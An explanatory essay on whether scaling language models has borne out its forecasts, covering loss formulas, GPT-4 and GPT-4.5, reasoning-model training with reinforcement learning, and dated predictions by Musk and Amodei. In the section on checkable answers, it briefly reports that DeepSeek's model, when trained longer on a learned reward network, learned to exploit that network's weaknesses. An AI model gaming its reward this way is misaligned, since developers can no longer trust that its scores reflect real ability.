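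They recorded each model's loss, which is the average penalty of −log p per token on text the model had not trained on. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the results lay close to straight lines. For a developer who divides computation C well between model size and data, the loss is

L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and on how software splits it into tokens. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so it cuts prediction error by 11%. A model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% on average (a geometric average). After the tenfold increase, its loss is 1.78 and the probability is 16.8%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the computation, or about a million times.

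The 2020 formula already included diminishing returns, since each further 11% reduction in loss required ten times as much compute as the last. Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for language models in a 2022 essay. Only a loss higher than the formula predicts would be evidence against it.

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's group also advised developers who had ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. By early 2022 the biggest models ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but developers had trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

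Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that the advice from Kaplan's group was wrong. They concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. Kaplan's group had shrunk the training adjustments on the same schedule in every run, regardless of length, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. Many of its models were also very small.

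DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters in 2021 had expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

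Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with three parts:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit from 240 results read off the coloured dots in a published chart. They found that the original constants were wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, so the practical advice still holds.

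With the corrected constants, a run of Chinchilla's size and three larger ones come out as follows.

| Computation | Loss under Kaplan's formula (start = 100%) | Loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula | Part above the floor | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 100% | 1.974 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 10 times | 89% | 1.921 | 0.104 | 14.6% |
| 100 times | 79% | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
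| 1,000 times | 71% | 1.863 | 0.046 | 15.5% |

Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the computation lowers total loss by less than 3% and lowers the part above the formula's floor by a third. Kaplan's formula has no floor, although his group noted that gains must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The larger rows are extrapolations, since the biggest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law's slope can differ between size ranges, and treats the law as a local fit to data rather than a theorem.

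### What the loss leaves out

Neither formula can be used to predict which abilities a larger model will have. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 completes a sum, and a larger model cuts its penalty on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The model goes from almost always wrong on sums to usually right, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.00005.

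Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of answers. At 95% per token it succeeds on 60% of answers, and at 99% it succeeds on 90%.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement on every test. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Gwern Branwen, one of the most enthusiastic early defenders, asked in his essay on GPT-3, "How do we predict what emerges when?" He had no answer and accepted that the curves didn't provide one.

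Some sceptics accepted the loss curve but rejected the conclusions defenders drew from it. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would enable wonderful new products but wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

### What the defenders forecast

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published on 28 May 2020, Gwern wrote that he had expected returns to start falling off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, but he found that "the scaling curves still are not bending". He thought it would be possible and useful to train models with trillions of parameters and to spend 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's budget.

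He also proposed a mechanism, using arithmetic as an example. A small network can predict some sums by memorising them, which is the easiest thing to learn early in training. As examples accumulate, storing each sum separately takes far more room than knowing how to add, so doing the arithmetic eventually becomes the simplest way to predict the text. He expected more general skills to develop in the same way.

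Gwern guessed from the graphs that benchmarks like WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, would "fall" by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored 70.2% on WinoGrande, Chinchilla scored 74.9%, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. People score about 94%. The forecast can't be checked exactly, because OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size and Gwern didn't define "fall", but its direction was clearly right.

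Gwern called text prediction "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and expected large pretrained models to become components of other systems. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, sounded more absolute when he said in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus has often quoted this, usually without the list that followed, which included better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. De Freitas was using "scale" in a broad sense.

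Ilya Sutskever's version, from about 2015, was a slogan Amodei likes to repeat: "The models, they just want to learn." In an August 2023 podcast interview, Amodei conceded that, on a naive view, training text would soon run out. He guessed that this would "not be a blocker" because there were many ways around it, which is a forecast more about the industry's resourcefulness than about pretraining.

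The most explicit forecast is in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where Leopold Aschenbrenner counted progress in factors of ten. He treated better algorithms as equivalent to more computation, since halving the computation a model needs has the same effect as doubling the computation available. He counted a third kind of gain, "unhobbling", separately.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
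|---|---|---|
| Larger computers | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Both together | 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent like a remote worker |

Unhobbling covers human feedback, written reasoning, tools, longer inputs and the software around the model. As evidence for its effect, Aschenbrenner cited a set of METR's tasks on which the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and a version with better post-training and tools nearly 40%. All three came from the same pretraining run. He thought unhobbling and better algorithms together might account for most of the gains.

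He also described a "data wall". Unless developers found something new, he wrote, they would run out of text to scrape for pretraining, and progress would plateau despite the investment. His forecast of another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore assumed several inventions that did not yet exist, and people who cite him as a believer in pure scaling have misread him.

### The wall, and the exchanges of 2022

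Marcus made the opposing case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so a lower loss was progress on the wrong measure. He called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, and suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because larger models had stopped improving on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

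Kaplan and colleagues would not have disputed that their laws were observations. Marcus's claim that some measures had stopped improving was more interesting, and Chinchilla's results made it possible to test within weeks. Chinchilla scored 43.6% without worked examples on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, while Gopher scored 29.5%, so training on more text helped with truthfulness. Marcus was right about toxicity, since Chinchilla's unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's.

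That summer Marcus and Scott Alexander exchanged essays. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post asked why some later GPT shouldn't solve every reasoning problem if each one solved more than the last. He said Marcus could not name a kind of problem that no GPT would ever solve. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had offered evidence, not proof. He cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by 442 researchers, who concluded that some abilities "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

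Alexander then gave a 40% probability that the first widely accepted general intelligence would involve no further paradigm shift beyond things like sensors and longer inputs. Marcus put the chance that a shift was needed at 90%, against Alexander's implied 60%, and the chance that explicit symbols were needed at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. Nobody can settle these forecasts until such a system exists, and the result will then depend on what counts as a paradigm shift.

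The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for something easier to check, a task on which even GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. The test is fair, but nobody has built the system it requires. Developers have added reinforcement learning, image input and tools, so a current model's success would not meet his condition.

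Aaronson also debated the psychologist Steven Pinker on his blog. Pinker doubted that each scaled-up GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but his main objection was that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets". He also distinguished two questions that others had conflated. GPT-3 needed the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech and a child needs about three years, which is good evidence that GPT-3 is a poor model of the human mind but much weaker evidence about what an engineer can build.

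Pinker added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, because its makers had not designed it to handle people's intentions. People now use language models for both, only partly because the models are larger. According to Situational Awareness, human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Pinker was right that predicting text did not by itself make a useful assistant, but training on human feedback was a simpler remedy than he supposed.

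### GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the best public test of the scaling forecasts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI trained it with 27 to 133 times the computation of GPT-3. According to its technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a thousandth of the computation. This is strong evidence for the scaling law because OpenAI made the prediction before the large run ended.

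GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on MMLU, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 89.8% of human experts. Training on human feedback did not explain the jump, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of its exam tests before that training and 74.0% after it. GPT-4 also did far better than GPT-3 on the ordinary Blocksworld planning problems. These results seem to count against the forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, although "smart" is too vague to score.

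Larger models did not fix every failure. As plain models grew, they kept improving on ordinary Blocksworld problems but hardly improved on versions of the same problems with scrambled names. The scaling curves did not show in advance which failures would shrink with size.

### The slowdown reports and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied mainly on unnamed sources. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) collected further signs, including the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". He also cited Elon Musk's Grok 3, which used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 and still made elementary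 mistakes.

In December Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, his reason was that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. A press report that Low (2024) reposted says he also thought existing data could still take AI further. He was talking about the supply of text, and did not claim that the scaling laws had failed.

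Rough arithmetic shows why he was worried. Aschenbrenner estimated that Common Crawl, a large public web archive, holds about 30 trillion tokens after simple removal of duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 1.5 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, only 7 to 34 times the estimates for GPT-4. Reusing text extends the limit. Four passes would allow 16 times the computation if repeated tokens taught a model as much as new ones, but they teach it less.

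OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, after announcing that the model would be its last without built-in reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. The scores are OpenAI's own. GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard chatbot model at the time, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model, tested here at its highest effort setting.

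| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| School mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $150 | $4.40 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, as defenders of scaling should have expected. Its largest advantage over o3-mini was in factual knowledge, which a model can only get from text. But a much cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning easily beat GPT-4.5 on problems with checkable answers. GPT-4.5 also scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

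The slowdown was real commercially, but it is unknown whether it departed from the scaling law, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's loss. A tenfold increase in training compute ought to produce a smaller improvement than the 27- to 133-fold increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Many people who called GPT-4.5 a disappointment were probably expecting a larger improvement than the law implied.

### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

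GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained it with less total computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch argued that OpenAI did this because reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave quicker gains for the money. It expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6, so it didn't conclude that scaling had ended.

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with low confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no "GPT-5 level" model would appear that year, meaning one generally agreed to be a huge leap in every area. GPT-5 could complete much longer tasks than GPT-4 on METR's measure, but there was no general agreement that it met his criterion. He instead expected models that would be good where companies can generate high-quality training data and only slightly better elsewhere, which describes the year fairly well, if a little harshly.

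Google made the clearest claim that pretraining was still producing gains. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders and a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, credited much of the improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pretraining and wrote that there were "No walls in sight". He had a strong interest in saying so, and Google published neither the model's size nor its loss. Better pretraining can also mean better data or a better design, which Aschenbrenner counted as algorithmic progress.

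The Mythos models that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are harder to use as evidence. Claude Mythos Preview had a longer time horizon on METR's tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, but METR tested it with tools and after extensive training beyond pretraining. Anthropic does not publish how it divides computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from a larger pretraining run.

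### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce general intelligence. Marcus says leaders of the field ridiculed him for this view in 2022.

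The survey collected opinions rather than testing the prediction, though, and its respondents chose to take part. The question also referred to "current approaches", which respondents in early 2025 could have read as including or excluding reasoning models. Someone who expected reinforcement learning to succeed could therefore have given the same answer as someone who expected all neural networks to fail.

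### Three verdicts on scale

Loss kept falling, as forecast, up to GPT-4, the last leading model for which OpenAI published evidence. It is unclear whether the trend continued. The abilities of later models suggest that the loss curve has not changed drastically, but abilities are an indirect guide to loss. Marcus was wrong to suggest in March 2022 that scaling was perhaps already near its limits, since GPT-4 arrived a year later. He also said that the scaling laws might not hold forever, which is still an open question.

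Defenders predicted that bigger models would fix earlier failures, and larger models do get right many of the questions their predecessors got wrong. The stronger claim, that size alone will eventually remove every failure, remains open by the same rule that leaves critics' predictions of "never" open, but the evidence so far is against it. Plain models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 and still failed on scrambled planning problems and new ARC puzzles, while much smaller models improved on both after reinforcement learning.

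The forecast that pretraining alone would reach general intelligence is also unresolved. It may remain so, because it had no deadline and the companies that could test it have stopped trying and now all combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and tools. Marcus's narrower claim of February 2025, that pure scaling had not produced general intelligence, was correct. Gwern and Aschenbrenner had never said that pretraining alone would be enough, so his criticism applies mainly to people who reduced their arguments to a slogan.

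## Reasoning models and which side predicted them

The small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on problems with checkable answers because it had an extra stage of training, which OpenAI had announced with its o1 model in September 2024. Defenders of language models call a model trained this way a scaled language model, while several critics say it confirms their earlier arguments.

### How the training works

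OpenAI has kept o1's design secret, so the most useful account of how a reasoning model is trained is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published four months after o1's release. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained a first version called R1-Zero without human-written solutions. Each training step had four parts.

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, putting its reasoning first and its answer last. A solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long.
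2. A program checked the solutions. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. Solutions also earned credit for using the required format.
3. The software compared each solution's reward r with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question, using the formula A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The software adjusted the weights to make the tokens in solutions with a positive A more likely and those in solutions with a negative A less likely. It limited how far one step could change the model.

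Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the format credit is the same for all. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If only one is right, it gets +3.9. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The pretrained model must therefore already be able to solve a problem occasionally. At a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts include a right one only 15% of the time.

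DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training didn't reward length, but the solutions grew steadily longer, presumably because those that included checks were right more often. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

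R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the public version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, which cut its AIME accuracy to 59.0%. Further reinforcement learning and other training raised it to 79.8%.

### More computation at answer time

A reasoning model can also use more computation on each question by writing more or making many attempts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for OpenAI's standard model and o1 on the same contest.

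| Model | One attempt | Most common answer of 64 | Best of 1,000, chosen by a scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | – |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

Choosing the most common answer from repeated attempts added 4 points to GPT-4o's score and 9 to o1's. This method helps only when the right answer is the most common one, and GPT-4o was wrong too often to gain much. Most of o1's advantage was already there on the first attempt, so it came from training and longer reasoning.

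Longer reasoning stops helping at some point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on 60 AIME problems with different caps on reasoning length. Accuracy was 28.2% at 500 tokens, 37.8% at 2,000 and 46.5% at 4,000. It peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell.

Without a cap, the effect of length is harder to measure. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder problems, so long answers may score low only because the questions are difficult. Some cases do show reasoning that went on too long. In one from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 found the right product of two nine-digit numbers and then failed to verify it. In another, it took a wrong approach to a contest problem and never recovered, which is the failure LeCun's formula describes.

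### How far the trend changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models from different years even as individual tests become too easy. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fitted the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025 with two straight lines that meet at a break. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

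The fitted break falls on 8 April 2024, and its 90% interval ends on 19 August, before o1 appeared in September. This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the method forces the trend lines before and after the break to meet. Their slopes differ by about 7 points a year, so a sudden jump of 3 points in September would look much like a bend in April.

Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump when it compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. On the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit overall was one line for plain models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. With data from 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year for the best models since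 September 2024 and 6 for plain models.

Comparing two models that share a pretrained base helps separate the effect of the new training from other improvements. These scores come from Epoch's table.

| Pretrained base | Plain version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 139.7 (R1) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

R1's gain equals about a year of progress for models without reasoning training. The extra training took only about 18% as much computation as DeepSeek used for V3, according to an estimate in Epoch's data. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4, but that took roughly ten times the computation and two years of other improvements.

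### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The training works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally, so it may only make existing abilities more reliable. DeepSeek's researchers lean towards this view, writing that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning. They also found that V3-Base's training data contained many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and some of that potential may have come from those answers.

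Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this idea in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their base models at k = 1, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often did better.

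For example, a hypothetical base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 95% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost the ability to solve two of the problems.

Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds also rewards luck. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would get 23% of problems right at least once in 256 tries. Yue's group checked some of the reasoning by hand. Wen and colleagues replied that year by counting only solutions whose reasoning another language model judged sound, and the trained models were ahead again by that measure.

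In *ProRL*, a group at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of problems. It solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's written solutions, so the result doesn't show what long training would do to a model fresh from pretraining.

The evidence supports Yue's group for short training runs on familiar kinds of problems, but longer runs seem able to add to what the base model could already do. Even if reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, it can still help, because a right answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

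### Who said so before September 2024

A prediction earns credit here only if someone made it before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

The clearest predictions of reasoning models came from defenders of language models. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that models could use far more computation per question, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions. Patel's friends in the field made a similar forecast that month. Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and wrote on Twitter that he would try to make the methods from games work generally. He then helped build o1.

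These forecasts were right, but Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI and Brown was describing his own project. The idea was also public. According to Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, many leading companies had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of learning behind the Go program AlphaGo. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had published *STaR*, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. On the day o1 was released, Jason Rute wrote in a forum thread for users of the proof checker Lean that o1's approach resembled what already worked in formal theorem proving (*OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, van Doorn, 2024).

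Defenders say that o1 is still a scaled language model. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued similarly in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported in late 2025, comparing next-token training to evolution, where simple rules applied at scale produce complex results. He is right about the design, since R1 uses the same network as V3 and still writes one token at a time. But "scaling" poorly describes what changed, because DeepSeek got its gain from a new training signal and relatively little extra computation.

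Kambhampati gave o1 a separate label, "large reasoning model", only after seeing its results, so the label can't count as a forecast. In a March 2024 essay, he had argued that extra training on planning problems would only turn planning into a kind of retrieval. o1-preview's gains on planning problems with misleading names are hard to explain as retrieval. He had recognized the value of a reliable outside checker, but he wanted it to check the model's answers in use, while DeepSeek used one during training.

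At Davos in January 2025, four months after o1, LeCun described "a little bit of an attempt to kind of bolt some warts on" language models so that they could do some reasoning and planning, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In March 2024, before o1, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model spends the same computation on each token however hard the question is, and that a better system would spend more on harder questions. He diagnosed the problem well, but his remedy was to search for an answer in an abstract numerical space before writing anything. His slides that month advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, whereas o1 used reinforcement learning to produce longer text.

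An older remark by LeCun, from 2016, has proved more accurate. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the bulk and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. R1 fits this quite well, because most of its computation went into pretraining and a small final stage of reinforcement learning made a large difference.

Marcus had advocated neurosymbolic AI for years before o1, so he can fairly claim some credit for the gains from tools and code. But R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME without a calculator or a search engine. Conventional programs checked its answers during training, which gives Marcus a partial claim to that result. However, he had argued for explicit symbols and rules within the system that does the reasoning, and nobody built any into R1.

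On the common scale, Aschenbrenner's forecast is borne out. Kambhampati's claim about retrieval is refuted for o1-preview, at least as a complete explanation. Marcus's position is split, because conventional software helped models that used tools, but reasoning models improved greatly without it. LeCun gave advice rather than a prediction, and nobody has yet shown whether his remedy would work better.

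### Beyond checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can't check an essay the way it checks a sum. OpenAI's first results showed uneven gains. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. On the GPQA science questions, o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the problems it trained o1 on, so outsiders can't tell whether the physics gain carried over from training on mathematics or came from training on physics.

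DeepSeek's published scores for each stage of building R1 separate the two effects better. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a language model acting as judge picks the tested model's replies over another model's.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
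| After further training on mixed examples | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| After final training, which added rewards for replies people like | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Training on checkable problems raised the contest score by 15 points and hardly changed the other scores. Replies improved much more once DeepSeek rewarded them directly, so reinforcement learning can work outside mathematics. But those rewards came from another neural network, and DeepSeek found that a model trained on them for longer learns to exploit that network's weaknesses, so it used them only in the last 400 steps. The researchers call scaling up the method for tasks without a reliable reward "an open challenge".

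Epoch AI's data support the same conclusion. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may have been slower on tasks that can't be checked automatically. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is scored automatically but showed no speed-up. It sets unusual machine-learning problems and allows five attempts with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained for these conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

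The newest results on open-ended work are poor. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead the index. The same month, METR's staff reviewed AI evaluations that models had designed for them and found none useful. Reasoning models may still have improved a good deal at such work without reaching a professional's standard.

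Amodei expects the gains to spread as companies train on a wider range of tasks. That forecast is still unsettled. Testing it would require tasks that companies have not trained on, graded by people who don't know which answers came from a model.

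## Defenders' dated forecasts of general intelligence and automated work

Amodei gave no date for his expectation that the gains will spread, but he dated some of his other forecasts. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner have also made several dated forecasts. Dates make forecasts easier to score, but most of these leave something else undefined, such as what "smarter" means or whose code the forecast covers.

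### Musk and the end of 2025

On 8 April 2024 Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, told the head of Norway's wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that Musk had earlier expected full general intelligence in 2029 and that he often sets dates too early. BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted a looser version from the same interview, that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would arrive "probably next year, within two years". The two versions set deadlines of the end of 2025 and April 2026.

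Musk's own later statement is the best evidence that his 2025 forecast failed. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said such an AI might arrive by the end of that year and "no later than next year", so he evidently did not think it existed yet. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside scoring of many forecasts, rates his 2025 date "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge. The April 2026 deadline failed too. Epoch AI later tried leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

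Musk's deadline moved back by one to two years in the 21 months between the two interviews, so it remained about as far away.

Less famous defenders also made forecasts that failed. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general intelligence by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. He failed this unusually clear test. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gave him a Brier score of 0.36. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline.

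### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he expected them to become more productive before AI took over those parts as well.

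Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 and nearly all of it by March 2026, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably took him to mean Anthropic's. Seven months after the forecast, it still doubted that the 90% figure had been reached there, although Amodei had already suggested that it had. In January 2026, Fortune judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic but wrong for code in general.

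The available figures measure different things.

| Whose code | Date | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | "maybe" 20–30% | Code in the company's repositories, by its chief executive's estimate |
| Anthropic | before February 2025 | low single digits | Merged code, meaning code that went into the shared codebase |
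| Anthropic | January 2026 | almost all | One product, Claude Cowork |
| Most other businesses | January 2026 | about 20–40% | Fortune's estimate |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Merged code |

Anthropic published its merged-code figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and nobody outside the company has checked them.

A high share of AI-written code at one laboratory is weak evidence of a high share overall. If companies like Anthropic produced 1% of the world's new code, and AI wrote 90% of that and 30% of everyone else's, the overall share would be 30.6%. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it makes the tool and its staff are among the keenest users. The share of lines AI writes also doesn't measure the share of work it does. If an engineer writes the same 100 lines as before and has the model add 900 lines of tests and small utilities, AI has written 90% of the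 code but replaced none of the engineer's own lines.

The forecast was wrong for code in general. It was probably wrong for Anthropic's code too, since the company described its figure as "over 80%" eight months after the deadline, which would be an unlikely way to describe 90%. But AI was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code shortly before Amodei spoke, so he was roughly right about the size of the change. He was wrong about the date, perhaps by a year.

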